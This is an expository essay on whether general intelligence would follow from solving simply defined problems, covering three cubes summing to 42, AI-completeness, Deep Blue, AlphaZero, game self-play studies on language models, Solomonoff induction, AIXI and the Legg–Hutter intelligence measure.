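# Whether general intelligence would follow from solving a few hard but simply defined problems

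## The claim and what it has to show

General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many settings, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how to give it to a machine. One approach is to identify the parts of general intelligence, such as memory, planning and language, and engineer each one. Some researchers think this is unnecessary. They would instead give a system one or a few problems that a person can state briefly and a machine can score automatically. They expect a system that solves these problems well enough to develop general ability as a by-product.

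The problems people have proposed include playing chess, predicting text, compressing data, pursuing reward and proving theorems. Sceptics reply that a system can solve such problems without general ability, or that solving them fully is as hard as building general intelligence directly.

### Terms

A simply defined problem has a short, exact statement and scoring rule, however hard it is to solve. Chess qualifies because its rules fit on a page or two and settle whether a position is checkmate. "Write a good novel" does not qualify because it has no exact scoring rule. The material a problem refers to can be very large, so "Predict the next word in this library" is simply defined, though most of what a system could learn from the task would come from the library.

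The definition of general intelligence given above is a working one. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, wrote that AI had no generally accepted definition of intelligence, and that many major figures in the field refused to offer a practical one. Under the working definition, general intelligence comes in degrees, and a machine could have it without thinking as people do. A machine with superhuman skill at one task and no skill at anything else does not have it.

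It also matters which part of a machine-learning system is supposed to be general, the learner or the learned model. The learner is the training procedure, and the learned model is what that procedure produces from data or experience. Suppose a program starts with the rules of chess, plays itself millions of times, and after each game adjusts a large set of numbers to favour the moves that won. The adjusting procedure is the learner, and the final set of numbers, which picks the moves, is the learned model. The same learner could produce a decent Go player if given the rules of Go, but the model learned from chess would be useless for Go.

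So "this chess program is general" can be true of the learner and false of the learned model. The difference has practical consequences, because a general learner still has to start from nothing, and practise, on each new task. A general learned model could take on a new task straight away or after a few examples. (The two can overlap: a learned model that picks up new tasks from examples while in use is a learner too.)

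### Three claims joined by "and"

Anyone who says that general intelligence would follow from solving some simply defined problem is committed to three things:

- the *requirement claim*: nothing can solve the problem well without general intelligence;
- the *transfer claim*: the ability gained by solving the problem carries over to other tasks;
- the *feasibility claim*: people can solve the problem with methods and resources they could actually have.

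The requirement claim, that only general intelligence can solve the problem, does not entail the transfer claim, that whatever solves it can do other things too. The intelligence may lie outside the finished system. For example, a team of mathematicians may need all their intelligence to write a program that answers one question and has no intelligence of its own. How likely transfer is depends partly on whether general intelligence consists mostly of one general method (the compact view) or of many specialised methods in combination (the ensemble view).

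A defender could drop the requirement claim and say only that a particular method, applied to the problem, tends to produce general ability, even though some narrow trick would have scored just as well. That position is respectable, but it credits the method and the data rather than the problem, and a high score would not be evidence of general ability until somebody had checked how the system got it. The problem must also be feasible, because one that nobody could ever solve is of no use to an engineer, even if solving it would yield general intelligence.

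The defender therefore needs all three claims to be true. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, and thought them independent, should give all three together about 51%. In fact they are not independent, and one of the dependencies weakens the defender's case, because making a problem more demanding tends to make the requirement claim more believable and the feasibility claim less so.

A critic has to refute only one claim, but the refutation applies only to the problem that claim is about. For example, showing that chess does not require general intelligence does not show whether predicting text requires it.

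### Writing 42 as a sum of three cubes

General intelligence would not follow from solving just any problem that is easy to state and very hard to solve. One such problem is whether the cubes of three whole numbers can add up to 42. The numbers can be negative, so their cubes can almost cancel and the numbers themselves can be enormous. The problem fits on one line, and any computer can check a proposed answer instantly.

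In 1953 the mathematician Louis Mordell asked a question of this type about the number 3. The following year Miller and Woollett ran a search on EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, and extended it to every number up to 100. Some numbers are hopeless from the start: a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9, so three cubes can never add up to a number that leaves 4 or 5. Among the rest, 42 was the last number below 100 without a solution when Booker and Sutherland (2020), in *On a question of Mordell*, reported one that their search had turned up in September 2019:

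$$(-80538738812075974)^3 + 80435758145817515^3 + 12602123297335631^3 = 42$$

Trying triples one after another is out of the question with numbers of seventeen digits. The search rests instead on a piece of school algebra. The sum $x^3+y^3$ always has $x+y$ as a factor. So if $x^3+y^3+z^3=42$, and $d$ is the size of $x+y$ ignoring its sign, then $d$ must divide $42-z^3$ exactly. The program goes through the possible values of $d$. For each one, $z$ can leave only certain remainders on division by $d$ (a little over two on average, among values of $d$ up to $10^{12}$ that allow any). Given $d$ and $z$, a quadratic equation yields $x$ and $y$, and these are whole numbers only when

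$$3d\,(4|42-z^3|-d^3)$$

is a perfect square. Further checks on remainders throw out most candidates before the program tests for a square. In an example that Booker and Sutherland work through, for the number 33 with $d=5$, the checks cut $2\times10^{15}$ candidates to about $5.5\times10^{9}$.

The program ran on a grid of about 500,000 volunteers' personal computers. The searches for 42, 3 and several other numbers used a total of several hundred core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year) and finished in a few weeks.

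So the feasibility claim held, though the solution took a great deal of arithmetic. The other two claims failed. The program ran a procedure that people had written for one family of equations, without any machine learning, and any general intelligence the project drew on was the mathematicians' own. Solving 42 did not settle the neighbouring cases. The same initial search covered eleven unresolved numbers below 1,000 and found solutions for three of them. The general conjecture, that every number outside the group known to have no solutions has infinitely many, remains open.

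Part of the difficulty was bad luck. By the mathematician Roger Heath-Brown's formula for how often solutions should occur, the expected number for 42 is 3.9 among numbers up to $10^{15}$, but there are none. A problem can stay unsolved for decades because its answer happens to lie far into the range that has to be searched, and we can learn very little from that kind of difficulty about how much understanding a solver needs.

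The sums of cubes example shows that a problem can be easy to state and remain unsolved for 65 years without requiring a very intelligent solver. Nobody has proposed this problem as a route to general intelligence, but it is tempting to infer that other long-unsolved problems would require great intelligence. Anyone who claims that solving such a problem would lead to general intelligence has to point to some further property of the problem. The usual candidate is breadth, meaning that a system would have to cope with many different things to solve it.

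### "AI-complete"

AI researchers informally call a task AI-complete if they believe it needs general intelligence. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo is usually credited with the term. LessWrong's *AI-complete*, a page on a discussion forum, names her as its originator, and Roman Yampolskiy's 2012 paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* dates the term to the 1980s. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a long-lived glossary of programmers' slang, gives two examples, which are seeing as well as a human and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human. According to the entry, such tasks may look self-contained, but every attempt at them had failed because of the amount of context they seem to need. The entry also describes AI-complete problems more bluntly as "just too hard".

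Montalvo modelled the term on "NP-complete", which computer scientists apply to the hardest problems among those whose answers a computer can check quickly. "NP-complete" gets its force from the idea of a reduction. To reduce problem A to problem B, as *Bringing Order to the Cognitive Fallacy Zoo* (2018) explains, is to solve A indirectly by turning it into B and then solving B. Theorists used reductions to prove that thousands of problems from physics, biology, industry and logic, with nothing obvious in common, are equivalent in the sense that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all of them. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats this as the great explanatory success of NP-completeness.

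The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", but it lacks the proofs that support that label. Nobody has a reduction from translating a poem to driving in snow, because neither task has been stated exactly enough to allow one. Calling both tasks AI-complete expresses a belief about each. The transfer claim needs a guarantee that a system that masters one can do the other, and the label doesn't provide it.

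The same gap also hinders attempts to prove that general intelligence is out of reach. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) examines an attempted proof that learning human-like behaviour is computationally intractable. One of its objections is that nobody can prove a reduction involving human behaviour without a rigorous mathematical definition of it, although experiments could perhaps check such a reduction.

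Yampolskiy tried to supply the missing formal definition. He imagines a "human oracle", a function that takes a string of text and returns whatever answer any human mind could have produced. He defines a problem as AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a fast procedure can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it. His first example is the Turing test, which a machine passes if its written replies are indistinguishable from a person's. His proof is that every problem the oracle can solve has a question and an answer in text, so an examiner could put the question to the machine during the test. He then reduces the Turing test to question answering, and question answering to speech understanding, using a text-to-speech program for the second conversion. He argues that chess is not AI-complete because a starting position on a standard board can encode only a limited amount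 of information.

The human oracle makes the claim close to true by definition. If a test may include any question that a human could answer, then a machine that answers every question in it as well as a human can answer all such questions. Small changes in the wording of a task also move it in or out of the class. Yampolskiy counts question answering as AI-complete only if a question may depend on earlier ones; he thought that IBM's quiz-playing system Watson could already handle questions that each stand alone. He quotes a 1992 encyclopedia of AI that puts vision in the class on a similar condition: "If we take 'interpreting' broadly enough".

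Machine translation is on his list of probable members. Large language models now translate well. A critic can infer from this that translation never needed general intelligence, while a defender can point out that these models do much more than translate, so the label alone doesn't settle the question.

### What counts as solving a problem

Much of this argument turns on the word "solved", which people use for at least three different standards.

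A system solves a problem *perfectly* if no possible system could do better on any instance of it. Booker and Sutherland solved the case of 42 in this sense, because a correct triple cannot be improved.

Solving a problem *at human level* could mean matching the best answer any human mind could give or matching the average human answer. Yampolskiy has a separate oracle for each standard, and a machine could meet the second standard while falling far short of the first.

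Finally, a system can solve a problem *at a benchmark's ceiling*. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A system reaches the ceiling when its score can't meaningfully rise any further, either because it gets nearly everything right or because the remaining misses are mistakes in the answer key.

Even in chess, programs can meet one of these standards without meeting another. By 2012, as Yampolskiy noted, programs were beating every human player. But nobody has worked out whether perfect play from the opening position leads to a win or a draw.

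Which of the three claims is doubtful depends largely on the standard someone has in mind. In vision, interpreting every possible image perfectly would include following the argument on a photographed page of a physics journal, so the requirement claim looks strong but the feasibility claim looks weak. Labelling the objects in a fixed collection of photographs is far more feasible and far less likely to require general intelligence. A defender who argues that perfect vision requires general intelligence, then cites a photograph-labelling score as evidence of feasibility, may be right on both points, but they concern different problems. Critics can make the same mistake by citing a narrow system's top benchmark score as proof that the problem never needed general intelligence, when the original argument was about solving it perfectly.

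## Chess and Go

Chess was an early candidate for a problem that only general intelligence could solve. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The idea was natural because people who play chess well have to plan, weigh alternatives and judge unfamiliar positions.

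The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder guess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought a program might one day beat every human player, but that it would have general intelligence, not just skill at chess, and would be as temperamental as a person. If invited to play, it might reply, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." This is the requirement claim, with "solved" meaning "better than any human". Hofstadter called it a personal opinion that he might well revise, and he later revised it.

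### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. It combined a very fast search with a scoring formula that people had written.

The search started from the position on the board and followed the legal moves, the replies to them, and so on to some depth. The program then scored the position at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side lead to about 1.5 million positions. A standard shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work by skipping the remaining replies to a move once one reply refutes it. With this shortcut and 480 purpose-built chips, Deep Blue examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second.

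The scoring formula added up about 8,000 features of a position, such as how exposed the king was and whether a pawn had a clear path to promotion. Engineers chose the features with advice from grandmasters and set most of the weights by hand.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, considered Hofstadter's prediction disproved even before the rematch. Deep Blue could not learn, and it could not say what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square might ever reach a white one. It could only produce an excellent next move. Davis still believed Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Davis thought Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step outside the game, find the machine's weaknesses and exploit them. A reasoner who can do this has abilities far beyond those of one who can't, even if later programs win every game. That may be true,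 but it concerns what general intelligence is good for and doesn't show that chess requires it.

Hofstadter gave up the chess claim himself. He told the *New York Times* in February 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. In a later profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he added that we learn nothing from Deep Blue's play about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. This also counts against Newell, Shaw and Simon, since their claim was about what the builders of such a machine would have understood. In a 2023 interview with Amy Jo Kim, *Doug Hofstadter*, he said his core beliefs about the distance between machines and human minds were collapsing, and he listed the computer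 victories at chess and Go among the milestones that machines had reached.

Asking for perfect chess would not save the claim as it stands. A short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, and it would have no more general intelligence than a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses. In practice, though, it would never finish. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning and games, estimates that chess has about $10^{47}$ possible positions, and visiting each one once at Deep Blue's top speed would take more than $10^{31}$ years. The requirement claim therefore needs to include a limit on computing: nothing can play this well *with this much computing* unless it is generally intelligent. The history of Go, and then of chess again, shows what happened as programs needed less search.

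### AlphaZero

Deep Blue's method did not work for Go, which allows far more moves per turn than chess. Nobody managed to write a good formula for scoring Go positions, so programs had to learn to judge them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned at first from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself. AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

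AlphaZero has two parts. One is a neural network, which takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $p$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and $v$ is a forecast of the result, from $-1$ for a loss to $+1$ for a win. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, which start out random.

The other part is a tree search, which uses the network's output to decide where to look. Each round of the search starts at the current position and moves down the tree of possible continuations. At every step it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

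$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average forecast from earlier rounds that went through this move, and $P$ is the network's probability for it. $N(s)$ counts the visits to the position, and $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the move. The second term is large for moves that have a high $P$ but have rarely been tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. When a round reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network forecasts the result from there, and the search adds that forecast to the average for each move along the path. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 such rounds before each move.

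Self-play connects the two parts. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing moves in proportion to how often the search visited them. At the end the rules supply a result $z$, which is $+1$, $0$ or $-1$. The learner then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pushes the forecast towards the actual result. In the second, $\pi$ is the share of visits the search gave to each move, so the network learns to guess at once what the search took 800 rounds to find. A better network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. No human games enter into it, and the only outside judgement of quality is who won.

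Training AlphaZero to play chess took about nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games and another 64 training the network. Shogi took 12 hours and Go 34. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest, searching about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers complained that the settings had handicapped Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

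That ratio matters for the version of the claim that limits computing, because AlphaZero's learned judgement replaced almost all of the brute search and the program could still only play chess. A defender can lower the limit again, to the handful of positions a human player considers, but nothing in this history suggests that a program that met the lower limit could do anything else.

### What was general about it

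*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one system can be both general and strong. Earlier champion programs in chess and shogi relied on knowledge specific to each game. AlphaZero used one design for chess, shogi and Go, and in Go it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero even though it did not use the board's symmetries.

The learning algorithm was general, but each model it produced could play only one game. Silver and colleagues kept almost every setting the same across the three games (they scaled one source of randomness to the typical number of legal moves) and trained a separate model for each, starting from random numbers. The chess model could not be run on shogi at all, because it takes in an 8-by-8 board and returns probabilities for 4,672 possible moves, while the shogi model takes in a 9-by-9 board and returns probabilities for 11,259.

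The three games AlphaZero learned are also similar, which narrows the range of ability it showed. In all of them, two players take turns, both see the whole board, an exact simulator of the rules takes almost no compute to run, and every game ends in a definite result. Few tasks outside board games have all these features. Even so, researchers have cited AlphaZero to support the view that maximising a reward is enough to produce general intelligence.

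None of this tests the transfer claim very well, because a network that can only output chess moves can't be tested on anything else. Researchers need a model that can play a game and also be tested on unrelated tasks to find out whether skill at the game carries over.

### Games for language models

Language models meet that condition, because they can read both a board and a maths problem as text and answer in text. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several of them by self-play on three very simple games. These were noughts and crosses, a negotiation in which two players trade resources that each values differently, and Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one card from a deck of three and play a single round of betting.

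One model played both sides. It wrote out some reasoning before each move and got $+1$, $0$ or $-1$ when the game ended. Training subtracted from each result the running average for that game and seat, so that the model wouldn't be rewarded just for moving first, which is an advantage in noughts and crosses. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

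Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks: six sets of maths problems, one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and one set of questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro). For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After SPIRAL |
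|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The biggest gains, about ten points, were in two Qwen "base" models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have had little or no further training in following instructions. Qwen3-4B-Base achieved most of its gain with just one of the three games, reaching 43.4 after training on Kuhn poker alone.

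Playing against an opponent that moved at random did not help the model. Against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than under self-play. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the model exploiting one opponent's habits. They also had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model split a problem into cases in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, as one would expect if it used a method where it suited the problem.

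Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. One task was based on Snake, an arcade game in which two snakes compete for apples. The model saw a board and had to name the best and worst next moves. In the other task, Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A program checked the answers and rewarded correct ones. Each task had 36,000 examples.

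Training on both tasks raised the model's average on three visual maths benchmarks from 47.7 to 50.6. MM-Eureka, which other researchers had trained from the same starting point on maths problems, scored 50.1. The model improved more in geometry, from 44.8 to 57.1, and on arithmetic and counting questions about scenes of simple objects, from 54.9 to 81.7. To check that the content of the reward mattered, Xie and colleagues replaced the correct Snake moves with random ones, and the gain almost vanished.

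Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Xie and colleagues report a lead of 28.7 points over MM-Eureka in geometry, but the lead comes entirely from one of two tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8%. MM-Eureka was ahead by about two points on the other. Since MM-Eureka does well on similar questions, its low score looks more like trouble with the answer format than weakness in geometry.

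The instructions given during Snake training included advice on how to think, written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (steps across plus steps up or down). Snake training alone raised the maths average by 1.7 points with this advice and by 0.3 without it, so most of the small improvement in maths depended on mathematical hints from another language model. The gain on counting questions remained without the hints, but every other model in the comparison that had started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B also improved on those questions, whatever its training data.

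### Reruns and rival explanations

Later work has reproduced some of SPIRAL's gains but not others. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On AMC-23, a set of competition problems, their trained model scored 45%, against 50% for the untrained model, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The set has only 40 problems, so the drop is a difference of two problems, and Liu and colleagues had averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. On the Minerva Math benchmark, the rerun reproduced a large gain, from about 24% to 42%. The mixed results look more like noisy measurement than a failed replication.

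Feng and colleagues also object in principle to rewarding only wins. Such a reward treats every way of winning alike, so it strengthens "king beats queen" as readily as "list the cases and compute the expected value", and only the second is useful outside poker. They had GPT-4 grade how abstract the reasoning in each game was and how well it developed from turn to turn, and adjusted the reward accordingly. The score on AMC-23 rose to 60%, and the score on a programming test rose by about ten points. If they are right about the cause, this is awkward for anyone defending simply defined problems, because the improvement came from replacing the short, exact scoring rule with the judgement of a large language model.

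Self-play may also account for less of the improvement than SPIRAL's results suggest. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as it reasoned through games, and then improved them by self-play. With SPIRAL's three games, imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on a set of 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 60.6, and self-play added only 1.9 points. Imitating an equal amount of the larger model's reasoning about logic, spatial and maths problems, instead of games, gave a score of 60.8.

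The choice of games has some effect. Li and colleagues had a language model invent 26 new games, and a model trained by imitation on the enlarged collection scored 62.5. Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, while holding the number of games played constant, raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. Results also depended heavily on the model. Mistral-Nemo, from another developer, gained nothing from imitating play on SPIRAL's games (42.7 against 43.1 before) but rose to 53.7 on the non-game problems. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), in which models learned from the results of game search, also describes transfer as conditional. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 24.1 to 36.6 on six maths benchmarks, while a larger Qwen model with its reasoning mode on was already near its ceiling in maths.

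### Did the games produce the ability?

In SPIRAL, language models got better at mathematics after playing noughts and crosses and a three-card poker game. But the models had already read an enormous amount of human text, including worked solutions, textbooks and arguments about poker. The games may have added an ability, or they may have taught the models to use one they already had.

Several results favour the second explanation. Science and general-knowledge scores rose along with the maths scores. Qwen3-4B-Base went from 47.2% to 58.5% on MMLU-Pro, and nothing in SPIRAL's games could have taught it chemistry or law. It must have used facts it already had better, or organised its answers better.

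SPIRAL's tests on unfamiliar games support the same conclusion. In a dice game called Pig, the untrained model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash. After training on noughts and crosses alone, it won 97.6%, but so did the standard instruction-following version of the same model, which had none of this training. Averaged over six games, the instruction-following version won 57.6% and the model trained on all three games won 59.5%. Ordinary instruction training also provides most of what looked like skill carried over from one game to another.

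The differences between models are harder to explain if the games themselves supply the ability. Training on the same three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by ten points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by two. Octothinker, a Llama model with a good deal of extra training on mathematical text, gained eight. The comparison isn't clean, because the Llama in the table had also had instruction training and Octothinker had not. A defender can fairly answer that a model needs some preparation to learn from the games, and that what it learns may still be real. The failure of random opponents and random labels also shows that the training does more than bring out abilities the model already has. But if the preparation determines whether the games add ten points or none, the games cannot be the main source of general ability.

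Training a model that has never read human text on the same games, then testing it on mathematics, would settle the matter. None of these studies did this, and it would be hard to do because a model without any language could not read the exam. AlphaZero comes closest. It started from random parameters and mastered games far deeper than Kuhn poker, but its training produced three separate players, one for each of three games.

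## Predicting any sequence: the theory

AlphaZero learned three similar board games, each separately. Predicting the next symbol of any sequence of 0s and 1s is an obvious candidate for a single problem that covers everything. The problem can be stated in one line, and a machine can score it by counting mistakes. Computers store all their data as 0s and 1s, including books, films and weather records, so a system that predicted every sequence well would have to learn every kind of pattern a computer can produce.

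In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described a method that does this in theory. The method, now called Solomonoff induction, takes only a few lines to define and has a strong guarantee, but no computer can run it.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The method uses a measure of simplicity called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs a piece of data. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two extremes. A string of a million 1s has a very short description ("one million ones"), while a record of a million coin tosses would probably need a description about a million bits long.

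The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, and the translator is the same length for every program. The choice of language makes little difference for long sequences, but it can make a large difference for short ones.

### Solomonoff induction by hand

The method has three steps:

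1. Give every possible program a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
2. Discard the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far.
3. Let the remaining programs vote on the next symbol. The probability of a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next symbol is 1.

When the next symbol arrives, steps 2 and 3 repeat. In symbols, let $M(x)$ be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the string $x$. Then

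$$P(\text{next is }1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

The weighting applies Occam's razor, the principle that simple explanations deserve more trust than complicated ones. But the method keeps every complicated explanation that still fits the data.

A real version would use every program for a universal machine, meaning an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose instead that only six programs exist:

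| Output | Length in bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for ever | 2 | 8/32 |
| 1 for ever | 2 | 8/32 |
| 01 repeated | 3 | 4/32 |
| 011 repeated | 4 | 2/32 |
| 010 repeated | 5 | 1/32 |
| 0101, then 0 for ever | 5 | 1/32 |

Let the true sequence be 010101… The votes then go as follows, in units of 1/32:

| Seen so far | Votes for 0 | Votes for 1 | Next symbol | Probability it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
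| nothing | 16 | 8 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 010 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 0101 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01010 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 010101 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After six symbols only the right program is left, and every later prediction is certain and correct.

### The bound on total error

The probabilities in the last column multiply to 1/6, which is also the right program's share of the starting weight (4 out of 24). The two match because each probability is the fraction of the remaining weight that survives that step, and in the end only the right program's weight survives. Since that weight is never removed, the product can never fall below the program's starting share, however long the sequence runs.

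A common way to score such forecasts is to add up $-\log_2$ of the probability given to each symbol that came, so that confident mistakes add the most to the total. The total here is about 2.6 bits, a little under the right program's length of 3 bits. Sterkenburg (2026) proves the general version in *Solomonoff Induction*. On every possible sequence, the total score of any weighted mixture of predictors is worse than that of any member with starting weight $w$ by at most $-\log w$.

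A similar bound covers data with real randomness in it, such as tosses of a biased coin. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, state it as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_t^2\right]\le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

Here $w$ is the starting weight of the process that really generates the data, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data it might generate. $\Delta_t^2$ measures the gap between the predicted and true probabilities at step $t$. It is the squared difference between their square roots, summed over the outcomes 0 and 1. If a 1,000-bit program describes the process, the total error over all time is at most about 693. Since the sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. According to Legg and colleagues, this means that a learner working alone has a total error no greater than the number of bits a teacher would need to tell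 it the truth.

This guarantee depends on the vote. A learner that always followed the single most heavily weighted explanation would have a much weaker guarantee, $21/w$. For a ten-bit explanation, that is about 21,500, compared with about 7 for the vote.

Lattimore and Hutter point out that the bound limits the total error but not when the error occurs. A predictor could satisfy the bound and still fail when someone needed it.

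### Why no computer can run it

In the six-program example, anyone can see what each program will output. On a universal machine, a program may run for a billion steps without writing anything, and it may or may not eventually write the next symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which will happen, a result known as the halting problem, so nobody can finish counting the votes.

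One could run all the programs for longer and longer, adding to each string's total weight as more programs produce it. These totals can only grow, but the prediction is a ratio of two of them, so it can rise or fall. It eventually converges on the right value, with no indication of how close it is.

### AIXI

Predicting well is not yet achieving goals, which is what general intelligence means here. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter added action to Solomonoff's theory and named the resulting agent AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, sets out how it works. The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a number $r_k$, the reward. This goes on until a final cycle $m$. AIXI chooses

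$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's vote. Each program $q$ is a possible environment that turns actions into observations and rewards, $U$ is the universal machine that runs it, and $\ell(q)$ is its length. The sum includes only the programs that would have produced everything seen so far, followed by one imagined future. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs cover the rest of the agent's life, with each $\max$ selecting the agent's best action and each $\sum$ averaging over what the environment might do next. Deep Blue's search had the same structure, except that it assumed the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average.

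Chess is one possible environment. The reward could be $+1$ for a win, $-1$ for a loss and 0 otherwise, and AIXI would start without knowing the rules. The same formula covers every other environment that a program can simulate.

Hutter argues that this one-line formula captures the essence of rational intelligence. The formula includes planning but not logical reasoning or creativity, which Hutter expects to emerge because they help to collect reward. He compares this to fractals, in which a rule as short as $z\to z^2+c$ generates endlessly detailed pictures.

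The proofs cover much less than the claim. They show that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. They also show that a variant of AIXI eventually collects as much reward as an agent that knew its environment from the start, where that is possible. But most of the claims about particular abilities had not been proved when Hutter wrote. Even for prediction, which is built into AIXI, he reported only weak results on how well it would do if rewarded for correct forecasts.

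AIXI cannot be run, for the same reason that Solomonoff's method cannot. A version that limits the length and running time of the programs is computable, though Goertzel calls it completely infeasible in practice in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published a much cruder approximation, which replaced the sum over all programs with a technique from data compression. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and Kuhn poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. This was a real advance in generality, but the games were tiny compared with the problems AIXI's formula covers.

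### The Legg–Hutter measure

Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same ingredients to define how intelligent any agent is. In Goertzel's statement of it, the measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

The agent is $\pi$ and its score is $\Upsilon(\pi)$. $E$ is the set of all computable environments that never pay out more than 1 in total reward. For each environment $\mu$ in $E$, $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity and $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. The score therefore adds up the agent's expected reward across all these environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI scores highest by construction.

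This is the strongest formal statement that one short definition covers general intelligence. If the definition is right, the requirement claim and the transfer claim both hold for the problem "maximise $\Upsilon$", because the test contains every computable task. Yampolskiy got the same result with his human oracle by putting every question into the test, but Legg and Hutter's test has an exact mathematical definition.

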